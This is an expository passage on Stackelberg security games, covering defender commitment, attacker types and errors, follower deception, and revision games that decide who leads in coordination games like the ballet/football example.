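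2. It could then skip stops to remove a little coverage from the targets the attacker had been willing to hit, until they were all equally attractive again and slightly better than the rest.
3. The attacker would have the same choices as before, but each of those targets would have more coverage than in the original commitment.
4. The defender would be better off, so the original commitment was not the best one.

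A defender who meets this condition can use the same coverage whether or not the attacker observes its strategy, and whatever probability it assigns to being observed. It has no reason to deviate, because its commitment is already a best response to the equilibrium mixed strategy of an attacker who can't observe it. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, a slight chance of a wrong report could undo the leader's advantage.

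### Guards who fly whole tours

Air marshals can't skip stops, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one of the flights, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one marshal can cover flights 1 and 2 together or flights 3 and 4 together.

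| | Defender's payoff with a marshal | Defender's payoff without | Attacker's payoff with a marshal | Attacker's payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Flight 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Flights 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender much prefers an attack on flight 1 to one on flight 2. If the marshal always covers those two flights, the attacker gets 2 from flight 1 and 3 from flight 2, and chooses flight 2. If the marshal covers them half the time, the attacker gets 3.5 from either, and chooses flight 1 if ties are broken in the defender's favour. The defender then gets 9.5 instead of −2, so it sends the marshal on flights 3 and 4 half the time, although the attacker would never choose them.

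In the simultaneous game, the defender can't influence the attacker by leaving flight 1 exposed, so the marshal always takes flights 1 and 2. The Stackelberg strategy is no longer a Nash strategy. The defender's ranking of the targets also affects coverage here. If its payoffs for flights 1 and 2 were swapped, it would welcome an attack on flight 2 and always keep the marshal on that pair.

To see how common such games are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many combinations of guards and schedules. With schedules of two or three targets and a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. Air marshals mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from, which are conditions where such games were rare, although real payoffs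 and schedules are not random.

### Several attacks at once

The defender's Stackelberg strategy fails to be a Nash strategy much more often when an attacker can hit several targets at the same time, even if each guard covers only one. In the random games with two or three attacks, this happened often for almost any number of guards and schedules.

Korzhyk and colleagues explain this with a target that the defender badly wants the attacker to avoid, but where a guard does little good once an attack comes. Suppose there are three targets, one guard and two attacks:

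| | Defender's payoff with a guard | Defender's payoff without | Attacker's payoff with a guard | Attacker's payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Targets 2 and 3 (each) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

If the attacker can see the defender's coverage, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time and targets 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each. The attacker's expected payoff is then 5/3 from any target and, with ties broken in the defender's favour, the attacker hits targets 2 and 3. The defender's expected payoff is −5.

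In the simultaneous game, the guard can't deter the attacker. Guarding target 1 saves only 1, whereas guarding target 2 or 3 saves 3 if that target is attacked, and at least one of those two has at least a 1/2 chance of being attacked. The guard therefore never covers target 1, the attacker always hits it, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5. If the attacker could make only one attack, the coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 would be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 whether or not the attacker could see it.

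The best commitment is usually easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but this also reverses when there are several attacks. For that case, Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, found a polynomial-time method for the Nash equilibrium but proved that computing the best commitment is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems with no known fast method.

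### Ties that the defender cannot break

With the monument and the power station, the defender could break a tie by shifting a little coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues noted that leaders can often do this, and later work relied on the same argument for guards who follow schedules. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this argument can fail for such guards.

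In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets A, B and C together or target D alone.

| | Attacker's payoff with a guard | Attacker's payoff without | Defender's payoff with a guard | Defender's payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| D | −8 | 4 | 30 | −3 |

If the guard covers A, B and C half the time, the attacker expects 0 from each of them and −2 from D. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker hits B, which gives the defender 50. But with slightly less coverage of the three, C becomes the most attractive, and with slightly more, A does. B is never strictly the best, so no small adjustment will make the attacker choose it, and the defender gets about 0 near the supposed optimum.

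The defender can do better by aiming for an attack that it can bring about. If the guard covers A, B and C just over 9/14 of the time, the attacker strictly prefers D, and the defender gets nearly 8.8. In another example, where the guard has four schedules, the strong equilibrium would give the defender −1/3. Small adjustments to it give at best −2/3, but a different commitment gives −1/2.

The trap depends on an exact coincidence, as it did with the ballet fan who got exactly 0 from football. Here the attacker's payoffs from A, B and C all reach zero at the same coverage. If the attacker gained 2.1 from B without a guard, B would be strictly the best at even coverage, and the defender could really get 50. If the attacker gained 1.9, B would never be among the best, and the defender could get only the 8.8 from D. An error of 0.1 in one estimate is therefore enough to decide between the two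 results. Experts who score targets in round numbers will produce such coincidences more often than chance would.

Guo and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't arise if guards can skip stops and the attacked target has some coverage, because the defender can then reduce the coverage of that target alone. For other games, they propose the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which always exists. It is the commitment with the highest payoff that the defender can guarantee, exactly or as closely as it likes, without help from the attacker.

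They also tested ten sets of random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards. In 18% to 38% of games, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than its strategy could guarantee, but a different strategy would have guaranteed more in only 4% to 14%. All the payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, so many targets had identical scores, which may have made troublesome ties more common than finer estimates would.

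The remedy is for the defender to test whether any coverage would make each target the attacker's only best choice, remove the targets that fail, and solve the remaining game with existing methods. In games with up to 400 targets, this took almost the same time as computing the strong equilibrium.

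## Attackers who are unknown to the defender or make mistakes

The ORIGAMI algorithm needs the attacker's exact payoffs and assumes that the attacker always attacks the target that is best for it. If the defender can't rely on either one of these conditions, it faces an uncertain outcome whatever it commits to, so its attitude to risk matters even if it never randomises.

Suppose a leader faces one of two equally likely types of follower. Plan A gives the leader 3 against the first type and 0 against the second, because they reply to it differently. Plan B gives 1 against both. If the leader knew the type, a ranking of the outcomes would be enough to choose A against the first and B against the second. Without knowing it, the leader has to compare a certain 1 with an even chance of 3 or 0. Plan A has the higher average payoff, 1.5 against 1. A more cautious leader, whose payoffs are the square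 roots of these, ranks the outcomes the same way but chooses B, because A now averages 0.87 and B still gives 1.

The leader who cares about the average chooses A if the chance of meeting the favourable type is above 33%, while the cautious leader chooses A only if that chance is above 58%.

A leader could avoid the comparison by judging each plan by its worst result. It would choose B however far apart its payoffs were, so it would again need only to rank them. But it would choose B even if the chance of facing the unfavourable type were one in a million.

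### Several types of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows the payoffs and probability of each follower type, but not which type it faces. The follower knows its own type and best-responds to the leader's commitment.

The defender's payoffs hardly affected the coverage in the game with one guard, a monument and a power station, but they can matter much more when there are two types of attacker. Suppose one attacker in four is the original type, who gains 4 from an unguarded monument and 2 from an unguarded power station, and the other three gain 2 from the monument and 4 from the power station. The original type switches targets when the guard is at the monument 2/3 of the time, and the common type switches when the guard is there 1/3 of the time. The defender's best coverage is one of these two. The table shows the expected loss for two defenders from the last section,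 one who loses 9 at an unguarded monument and 3 at an unguarded power station, and one who loses 5 and 3.

| | Guard at the monument 2/3 of the time | Guard at the monument 1/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender who loses 9 or 3** | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| **Defender who loses 5 or 3** | 1.92 | 1.58 |

Both defenders rank the outcomes in the same order and would choose 2/3 coverage against the original type alone. When the attacker could be either type, they choose different coverage because each has to weigh a loss to one type against a loss to the other.

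Finding the best commitment also becomes much harder when there are several attacker types. With one type, Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves one linear program for each possible reply. With several, it solves one for each combination of replies, and ten types choosing among eight targets have more than a billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem with several types is NP-hard.

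Even an approximately optimal commitment is hard to find. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show that a leader can pick one follower type at random and make the best commitment against it. With ten types and no negative payoffs, this leader can expect at least a tenth of the best possible payoff. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a substantially larger share unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution. The proof starts from the hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes a follower type, and the leader cannot get two linked types to both make the reply it wants.

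In practice, defenders use exact methods that may be slow. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presented one of these, DOBSS, which ARMOR uses at Los Angeles airport. DOBSS solves a mixed-integer program, in which the leader's probabilities can take fractional values, but the variables that record whether a given type chooses a given reply must be 0 or 1. Ten types and eight targets need only 80 of these 0-or-1 variables, and the solver can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Later exact methods are faster because they first solve the game for small groups of types, then use the results to narrow the search for the whole game.

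A defender may not be able to put probabilities on the types. Letchford and colleagues also study a leader who knows only a range for each of the follower's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, between 1 and 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, between 1 and 2 |

The leader gets 1 if the follower chooses Right against Up or Left against Down. If the leader plays Up less than a third of the time, the follower is sure to choose Right, and the leader gets less than 1/3. If it plays Up more than two-thirds of the time, the follower is sure to choose Left, and the leader again gets less than 1/3. In between, the follower may choose either, and the leader's best guarantee is 1/2, which it gets by playing Up half the time. If it knew that the follower's payoffs were 2 for Up and Left and 1 for Down and Right, it could play Up just over a third of the time and get nearly 2/3. Finding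 the best guarantee is NP-hard in general when the leader knows only ranges for the follower's payoffs. Letchford and colleagues showed that even approximating it roughly is NP-hard when the leader has a list of possible follower types but no probabilities for them.

*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) presents a method that does not require the two sides to know each other's payoffs. The defender uses its uncertainty about the attacker's aims to estimate how likely each attack is, then maximises its expected utility, which already reflects its attitude to risk.

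### Attackers who make mistakes

Even an attacker whose payoffs the defender knows may not choose the best target. In the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, a follower chooses better replies more often but can choose any of them. If reply *j* gives the follower an expected payoff of *u*(*j*), its probability is

exp(*λu*(*j*)) / [sum over all replies *k* of exp(*λu*(*k*))].

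The number *λ* measures how accurately the follower chooses. If it is 0, every reply is equally likely, and as it grows, the follower comes closer to always choosing the best one. For a given *λ*, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the follower's payoffs, including how large they are. Doubling all the payoffs therefore has the same effect as doubling *λ*, whereas a perfect best-responder would not change its choice.

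Suppose an attacker of the original type chooses in this way. The two targets are equally good for the attacker against the usual coverage of 2/3, so it hits each half the time for any finite *λ*. The defender who loses 9 or 3 was counting on an attack on the power station, for a loss of 2. Its expected loss is now 2.5, which it can reduce by guarding the monument more.

| Accuracy *λ* | Best coverage of the monument | Loss with the best coverage | Loss with coverage of 2/3 |
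|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 100% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 71% | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Perfect best response | 67% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The best coverage now also depends on the defender's payoffs. If *λ* is 1, the defender who loses 5 or 3 should guard the monument 69% of the time instead of 80%. A defender who loses 3 at the monument and 9 at the power station should guard the monument 38% of the time. If the attacker always made the best response, all three defenders would guard the monument 67% of the time.

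According to *Responding to Promises* (2024), there is no known polynomial-time method for finding the leader's best commitment in general games, even against a single quantal-response follower. Security games have more structure, and the patent *Optimal Strategies in Security Games* names two algorithms for them, GOSAQ and PASAQ.

Researchers have tested such models by having people play the attacker. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. They compared six ways of choosing the guards' probabilities and varied how much the players could observe of the guards' behaviour. The best method earned the defender significantly more than the others, including one that assumed a perfect attacker. It allowed for people's tendency to settle for nearly best replies and, when they have seen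 little evidence, to judge probabilities to be more equal than they are.

Later experiments compared two responses to this problem. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) modeled how people choose, computing guards' strategies against quantal response, and these strategies did better against human players than the 2010 method. MATCH, an algorithm that Pita and colleagues published in 2012, does without such a model. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from it. MATCH beat the quantal-response strategy.

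Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) then revised the behavioural model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. Their attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of its coverage, reward and penalty, rather than by multiplying payoffs by probabilities, and chooses higher-scoring targets more often. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, strategies based on this model did significantly better than MATCH. Security intelligence experts chose more rationally than the online workers who made up most of the players, but the behavioural model still did better against them than an approach that assumed perfect rationality. All these experiments used small stakes, so they are better evidence about how people read odds than about how a committed attacker would plan.

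### Allowing for any nearly best reply

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes less about the follower's mistakes than quantal response does. The follower may choose any reply whose expected payoff is less than a fixed tolerance *δ* below that of the best reply. The leader assumes the follower will choose whichever of these replies is worst for the leader, and commits to the mix with the highest payoff under that assumption. The cause of the mistake doesn't matter. The follower may have calculated badly or misjudged the leader's probabilities, or the leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs.

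In Conitzer's game with Up and Down, for example, the leader wanted the follower to choose Right, so it played Down with probability 1/2, which made the follower indifferent between Left and Right. With a tolerance of *δ*, the follower's payoff from Right must exceed its payoff from Left by *δ*, so the leader plays Down with probability (1 + *δ*)/2.

| Tolerance *δ* | Probability of Down | Leader's guaranteed payoff |
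|---|---|---|
| 0, ties broken in the leader's favour | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The leader who thought the follower's payoff for Up and Left was 1, when it was really 1.1, got 0.5 by mixing evenly. With a tolerance of 0.1, that leader would play Down 55% of the time and get 2.45, whether the payoff is 1 or 1.1.

The sudden drop at the bottom of the table can happen in other games too. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest margin by which the leader can make any given reply better for the follower than all the others. In this game, Δ is 1. Once the tolerance exceeds Δ, the leader can no longer rule out some replies, and its guaranteed payoff may drop suddenly.

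Below the gap, the loss is limited. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader's robust payoff is at least its payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium minus *δ*/Δ. The proof builds a commitment that achieves this:

1. Take the leader's mix from the strong equilibrium. The reply the leader wants is a best response to it, perhaps only by a tie.
2. Take another mix, to which the same reply is better than any other by at least Δ.
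3. Play the second mix with probability *δ*/Δ and the first the rest of the time. The wanted reply is now better than any other by at least *δ*, so the follower has no other nearly best reply.
4. The leader loses at most 1, the whole range of payoffs, and only with probability *δ*/Δ.

In Conitzer's game, this recipe combines the even mix with Down and gives exactly the probabilities in the table.

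The recipe does not always work this well. Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which the leader's ordinary Stackelberg strategy and its safest strategy both fall short of the robust payoff by at least a quarter of the payoff range. They also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the robust commitment, or even to approximate it very closely. The hard cases combine a small inducibility gap with a large tolerance. The solution requires no probabilities for the follower's errors, but it requires cardinal payoffs because the tolerance is a difference between two payoffs.

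Some departures from best response don't hurt the leader. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (White, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) considers a follower who is content with any payoff above some minimum. It proves that a leader limited to pure strategies does at least as well against this follower as against a best-responder, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This condition matters a great deal because such a follower has many ties. In Bagwell's game, for example, a follower content with a payoff of 3 is indifferent between its two replies whatever the leader does. The leader gets 6 if the follower breaks ties in its favor but only 4 if it doesn't, compared with 5 against a best-responder.

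The result can fail for mixed commitments, although White and colleagues expected it to hold for them too, based on simulations with random payoffs. Suppose that in Conitzer's game the follower's payoff for Up and Left is 0.5 instead of 1. A best-responder chooses Right once the probability of Down reaches 1/3, which gives the leader 2.67. A follower who is content with 0.5 chooses the column more likely to give at least that much. This is Right only if Down has a probability of at least 1/2, so the leader gets 2.5.

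### Learning from the replies

A leader who plays repeatedly can try to learn the follower's payoffs. In the game with the monument and the power station, a defender facing a single type of attacker needs to learn only the coverage at which the attacker switches targets. The defender can start with coverage of 1/2, see an attack on the monument, try 3/4, see an attack on the power station, and keep halving the interval. Ten attempts locate the switch to within a tenth of a percentage point. Letchford and colleagues extend this search to games with many actions. They concede that learning this way may do too much harm in real security work, where each attempt is an attack, and suggest that the method may suit electronic commerce better.

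The robust equilibrium helps when the estimates are imprecise. In Gan and colleagues' version, the learner can try any pair of actions and see both players' payoffs, with random noise. By their formula, about 1,000 trials of each pair in a two-by-two game are enough to estimate every payoff to within 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The follower's real best reply may not be the best in the estimated game, but it will be close, so the leader can guard against the estimation error by adding twice its size to the tolerance.

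Learning is much harder when the follower may be any of several unknown types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who knows neither the types' payoffs nor their probabilities. It measures the leader's regret, the total payoff lost over all rounds compared with always playing the best commitment.

If the leader sees only the follower's action in each round, any learning method can fail badly. Bollini and colleagues constructed a family of games in which the leader gains only if its commitment lies in a tiny region. Every commitment outside the region produces the same feedback, so the leader has nothing to guide its search. The number of possible regions doubles with each extra binary digit in the numerator or denominator of the payoffs. With 32-bit payoffs, regret can be on the order of 2⁶⁴, even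 with few actions and types.

If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, the problem becomes manageable. Bollini and colleagues give a method that works in stages:

1. Estimate how common each type is, and set aside the types too rare to matter yet.
2. Find the commitments at which each of the common types switches replies.
3. Discard the commitments that are clearly worse than the best.
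4. Halve the permitted error and start again with the commitments that are left.

The regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. A police force would therefore gain more from learning who its attackers were and what they wanted than from a longer list of the targets they hit.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

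Letchford and colleagues assumed that the leader meets a new follower in each round, or one who cares only about the present, so the follower has no reason to mislead the leader. Gan et al., in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, drop this assumption and let the follower imitate another type throughout the learning period. The leader then learns the best commitment against the imitated type instead of the follower's true type.

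Suppose the defender who loses 9 or 3 is searching for the coverage at which the attacker switches targets. The attacker gains 4 from the monument but behaves as if it gained 5, so it keeps hitting the monument while the defender tries coverage between 67% and 71%, even though the power station would gain it slightly more. The defender concludes that it must guard the monument just over 71% of the time. This leaves the power station more exposed, and the attacker hits it from then on. The attacker's payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.43, and the defender's loss rises from 2 to 2.14.

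After the learning period, the attacker no longer needs to pretend. Attacking the power station is its real best response to the new coverage, so the defender will never see anything that contradicts its estimate. But if the attacker exaggerated too far and behaved as if the monument were worth 8, the defender would prefer an attack there and would adjust its coverage to cause one, leaving the attacker with about 0.8.

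Gan et al. show that the leader can reduce such losses by deciding in advance how it will respond to each type the follower might appear to be. In the example, a defender who always used coverage of 2/3 would make the deception pointless but do worse against an attacker who really valued the monument at 5. The best policy balances these losses, but it is often hard to compute, even in games where the ordinary best commitment is easy to compute.

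### Wrong beliefs that cost less

A leader may also change its view of the follower during a game. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2026), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, found that a correct view does not always serve the leader best.

In one example, a quantity starts at 7.6 and grows by 70% in each of five steps unless the players push it down. Both players want it near zero but dislike effort. The leader announces a plan for all five steps, and the follower best-responds to it. After three steps, the leader makes a new plan for the last two.

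| | Leader's first push | Follower's first push | Leader's cost, first three steps | Leader's cost afterwards | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief about the follower | 4.60 | 7.53 | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 |
| Belief that effort costs the follower about half as much as it does | 2.28 | 13.43 | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 |

The mistaken leader expects the follower to do more of the work, so it announces a smaller effort. This leaves the follower with a larger problem, and it does work harder. The correct belief would give the lowest cost if the leader kept to its original plan, but that plan accepts a high cost early on to reduce later costs, and the leader abandons it halfway.

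A mistaken belief can also lower the leader's cost when the leader reconsiders at every step. In another example, a leader with the correct belief offsets about 53% of the current quantity at each step, and its total cost is 347.2. A leader who greatly overestimates the follower's willingness to work offsets only about 2%, so the follower does more and the leader's total cost is only 299.4. The mistake has the same effect as a commitment to do little, which a leader who understands the follower can't credibly make because it would want to help at the next step.

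Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations for each setting they compared. The leader had to follow a path while avoiding a follower who might be chasing it, ignoring it or keeping away. When the follower was chasing or avoiding the leader, some wrong beliefs about its intention occasionally gave the lowest cost. On average, though, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost, and wrong beliefs led to much higher costs. A leader who started out unsure and updated its belief after each move did nearly as well as one who knew the follower's intention from the start.

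## Players who can revise at different rates

A leader can usually still change its choice to some extent, and a follower is rarely certain to have time to respond. In the venue game, the bus might arrive in time, and the car might get caught in traffic. Several models therefore treat speed as a matter of degree, ranging from simultaneous play, where neither player can respond to the other, to Stackelberg leadership, where one player always can and the other never can. Between these extremes, the slower player usually has the advantage in games like the venue game, but faster players can win if they care more about the result.

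### Bookings that become final at a deadline

Suppose the two fans book tickets online and can see each other's bookings. They can rebook for free until six o'clock, when the bookings become final, but each checks only at random times. The football fan checks once an hour on average, and the ballet fan twice. Each fan gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at that fan's favourite venue, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they end up apart.

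Revision games can model players who revise at different rates. Players start with prepared actions, get random chances to revise them, and receive payoffs that depend only on the actions in place at the deadline. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) developed this type of model and showed that revisions can help players cooperate. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) found that revisions can also narrow the possible outcomes, often to just one, when each player has only a few actions.

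Revising carries no penalty here, unlike in Caruana and Einav's model. A booking commits a fan only because the fan may not get another chance to change it.

Suppose each fan has booked their own favourite, and one of them gets a chance to revise. Giving way secures a payoff of 1. Holding out could bring 2, if the other fan checks in time and gives way, or 0. Just before six o'clock, the other fan is unlikely to check again, so giving way is better. Earlier in the afternoon, holding out is more attractive. Each fan's critical time is the moment when the two options are worth the same, assuming both fans would give way at their next chance from then on.

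For the football fan, this moment comes about 18 minutes before the deadline. There is then a 40% chance that neither fan checks again, a 40% chance that the ballet fan checks first, which gives the football fan 2, and a 20% chance that the football fan checks first, gives way and gets 1. The football fan's average payoff is therefore 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, the same as from giving way immediately.

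The ballet fan's critical time is about 28 minutes before the deadline. The ballet fan has to start earlier because the football fan checks less often and so is less likely to give way in time.

Calcagno and colleagues give a formula for each critical time. Let *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ be the average number of chances per hour that players 1 and 2 get to revise. Let *g* be what a player gains by getting their way rather than giving way, divided by what they gain by giving way rather than ending up apart. The critical times, in hours before the deadline, are then

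*T*₁ = ln[1 + (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)/(*λ*₂*g*₁)] / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)

*T*₂ = ln[1 + (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)/(*λ*₁*g*₂)] / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂).

If the ballet fan is player 1, then *λ*₁ = 2, *λ*₂ = 1 and both values of *g* are (2 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 1. The formulas give ln(4)/3 and ln(2.5)/3 hours, or about 28 and 18 minutes.

The player whose critical time is closer to the deadline gets their preferred outcome, provided the bookings open early enough. The argument works backwards:

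1. In the last 18 minutes, a fan whose booking doesn't match the other's changes it at the first chance.
2. Just before that, the football fan would rather hold out, because the ballet fan would still give way.
3. The ballet fan, who would have given way even to a football fan who might do the same, certainly gives way to one who won't.
4. Earlier still, the football fan books football whatever the ballet fan has booked. If the ballet fan checks before the 18-minute mark, they will meet at the football. If not, the football fan has lost nothing, because at that mark holding out is worth as much as giving way.

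If the fans choose their own first bookings and the deadline is far enough away, both book football from the start and never change. The football fan gets their preferred event because they check less often.

### When the faster player wins

Now suppose the ballet fan's payoff from meeting at the ballet rises from 2 to 5. The ballet fan still ranks the outcomes in the same order and checks twice as often, but *g*₁ is now 4. The ballet fan's critical time moves to 11 minutes before the deadline, which is later than the football fan's, so they meet at the ballet.

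| Ballet fan's best payoff | Ballet fan's critical time | Football fan's critical time | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 minutes before the deadline | 18 minutes | Football |
| 3 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | Not determined |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 18 minutes | Ballet |

The break-even payoff is 3. At that point the model has several equilibria and doesn't predict where the fans will meet.

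The player with the larger *g*/*λ* wins, so a player who revises twice as often needs a *g* more than twice as large. In this game, a ballet fan who revises *n* times as often as the football fan needs a best payoff of more than *n* + 1 to win. For any fixed payoffs, the slower player therefore wins once the difference in speed is large enough, and the ranking of payoffs is again enough to predict the outcome, as in Stackelberg's model.

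The number *g* depends only on where a player's middle outcome lies between the worst and the best, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures. We can therefore compare *g*₁ with *g*₂ without comparing the fans' happiness. But *g* does depend on a player's attitude to risk. If the ballet fan's 5, 1 and 0 were sums of money, and this fan were cautious enough to value them at their square roots, the best payoff would be 2.24, which is below 3, so the fans would meet at the football again.

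The two fans must revise at different moments, and each must see what the other has booked. If they couldn't see each other's bookings, the result would be the same as in simultaneous play. If they always revised at the same moments, both venues would remain possible, because each fan would go wherever they expected the other to go. Calcagno and colleagues showed that both venues remain possible even with a few separate chances to revise, if nearly all the chances are simultaneous.

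They suggest that some stock exchanges meet these conditions. For half an hour before the market opens, traders on Nasdaq or Euronext can submit, change or withdraw orders that everyone can see, and only the orders still in place at the opening are binding.

Calcagno and colleagues also studied games with an outcome that both players like best. In one example, each player gets 2 if they choose Up and Left, and 1 if they choose Down and Right. Player 1 gets −10 by choosing Up when player 2 chooses Right, and player 2 gets −10 by choosing Left when player 1 chooses Down. In simultaneous play, Down and Right look sensible because they are safer. If the players can revise their choices and have enough time, they almost certainly end up at Up and Left. For example, if player 1 switches to Up four hours before the deadline and player 2 checks hourly on average, the chance that player 2 fails to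 follow is 1.8%, so player 1's expected payoff is at least 1.78.

With three players, this can fail even if they all like the same outcome best, because after one player switches, two others may still have to. Calcagno and colleagues give an example where the result depends on the players' starting actions. The best outcome is still certain if the players' preferences are similar enough.

### One chance to change

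Libich and colleagues use a simpler model that Libich and Nguyen (2013) introduced in *Macro Meets Micro*. Both players choose at the same time, then see each other's choices. Each then has a known probability of getting one chance to revise, but doesn't know whether the other gets one too. This resembles a standard model in macroeconomics, in which firms can change their prices only at random times.

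Libich and colleagues call this stochastic leadership. The player less likely to get a chance to revise is the stochastic leader, and the other is the stochastic follower. The game is simultaneous if both players' probabilities of getting that chance are 0, and it has a Stackelberg leader and follower if one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

In the original venue game, with payoffs of 5, 2 and 0, let *m* be the probability that the football fan can change venues, and *f* the probability that the ballet fan can. Libich and colleagues ask when the football fan would insist on football from start to finish whatever the ballet fan did at first. Three conditions must hold:

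1. **The ballet fan gives way.** Suppose the fans start at different venues, and the ballet fan fears that the football fan will come to the ballet if possible. Going to the football gives the ballet fan 2(1 − *m*) on average, and staying gives 5*m*. The ballet fan goes even in this worst case if *m* is below 2/7.
2. **The football fan stays.** If the ballet fan will come when possible, staying at the football is worth 5*f* to the football fan, and going to the ballet is worth 2(1 − *f*). The football fan stays if *f* is above 2/7.
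3. **The football fan starts at the football.** Going to the ballet from the start would guarantee 2, if the ballet fan started there and stayed. Insisting on football is worth 5*f*, which is more than 2 if *f* is above 2/5.

The third condition is stricter than the second, so the football fan is certain to get football if *m* is below 2/7 and *f* is above 2/5. By the same reasoning, the ballet fan is certain to get ballet if *f* is below 2/7 and *m* is above 2/5.

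| Chance that the football fan can revise | Chance that the ballet fan can revise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Above 2/5 | Both go to the football |
| Above 2/5 | Below 2/7 | Both go to the ballet |
| Any other combination | | Several equilibria |

Each of the first two regions covers about 17% of the possible combinations of *m* and *f*, so the model doesn't predict a single outcome for the remaining two-thirds or so. Even a football fan who can never revise isn't sure of getting football if the ballet fan can revise only 30% of the time, because the ballet fan would too often be unable to follow. In the game with a deadline, by contrast, any difference in speed gives the slower of two otherwise identical players their favourite outcome, because the players have many chances to revise and the slower one can wait for the other to follow.

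All these thresholds depend on the exact payoffs. Libich and colleagues cite experiments in which the size of the stakes, or a difference between the players' payoffs, affected whether people coordinated. These experiments support the claim that exact payoffs matter, but they don't test how the chance to revise affects who leads.

Libich and colleagues also apply the model to climate policy. In one version, two countries each get 8 if both cut emissions sharply and 0 if neither does. If only one cuts emissions, it gets −4 and the other gets 4. The same three conditions imply that both countries are certain to cut emissions if the probability of being able to revise policy is below one half for one country and above one half for the other. Two equally flexible countries might fail to coordinate, although both prefer the same outcome. Libich and colleagues suggest that the United States may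 be the less flexible country and China the more flexible, but they don't estimate either probability.

### The role swap

Suppose the ballet fan comes to care more about ballet, so that their payoff from meeting there rises from 5 to *r*. The ballet fan is now willing to start at the ballet and stay there if *rm* is more than 2, so the threshold for *m* falls from 2/5 to 2/*r*. The football fan's payoffs haven't changed, so the football fan still gives way if *f* is below 2/7. The ballet fan therefore gets ballet for certain if

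*m* > 2/*r* and *f* < 2/7.

A role swap happens when these conditions hold but the ballet fan is the more flexible player (*f* is greater than *m*). This is possible only if 2/*r* is less than 2/7, so *r* must be greater than 7. Libich and colleagues use a payoff above 11 in their text and draw their graph for a payoff of 11. That is more than enough for a role swap, because their formula gives a threshold of 7 for the game with two actions.

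For example, suppose *r* is 10, the football fan can revise 22% of the time and the ballet fan can revise 27% of the time. Insisting on ballet is worthwhile for the ballet fan if the football fan can follow at least 20% of the time. When the ballet fan is at the ballet, the football fan doesn't expect them to leave often enough to make staying away worthwhile. The only equilibrium outcome is for both to go to the ballet, even though the ballet fan can revise more often. If *r* were still 5, the same probabilities would allow several equilibria.

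Caring more about ballet therefore strengthens the ballet fan's position. In the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, it had the opposite effect because the football fan went to the ballet less often.

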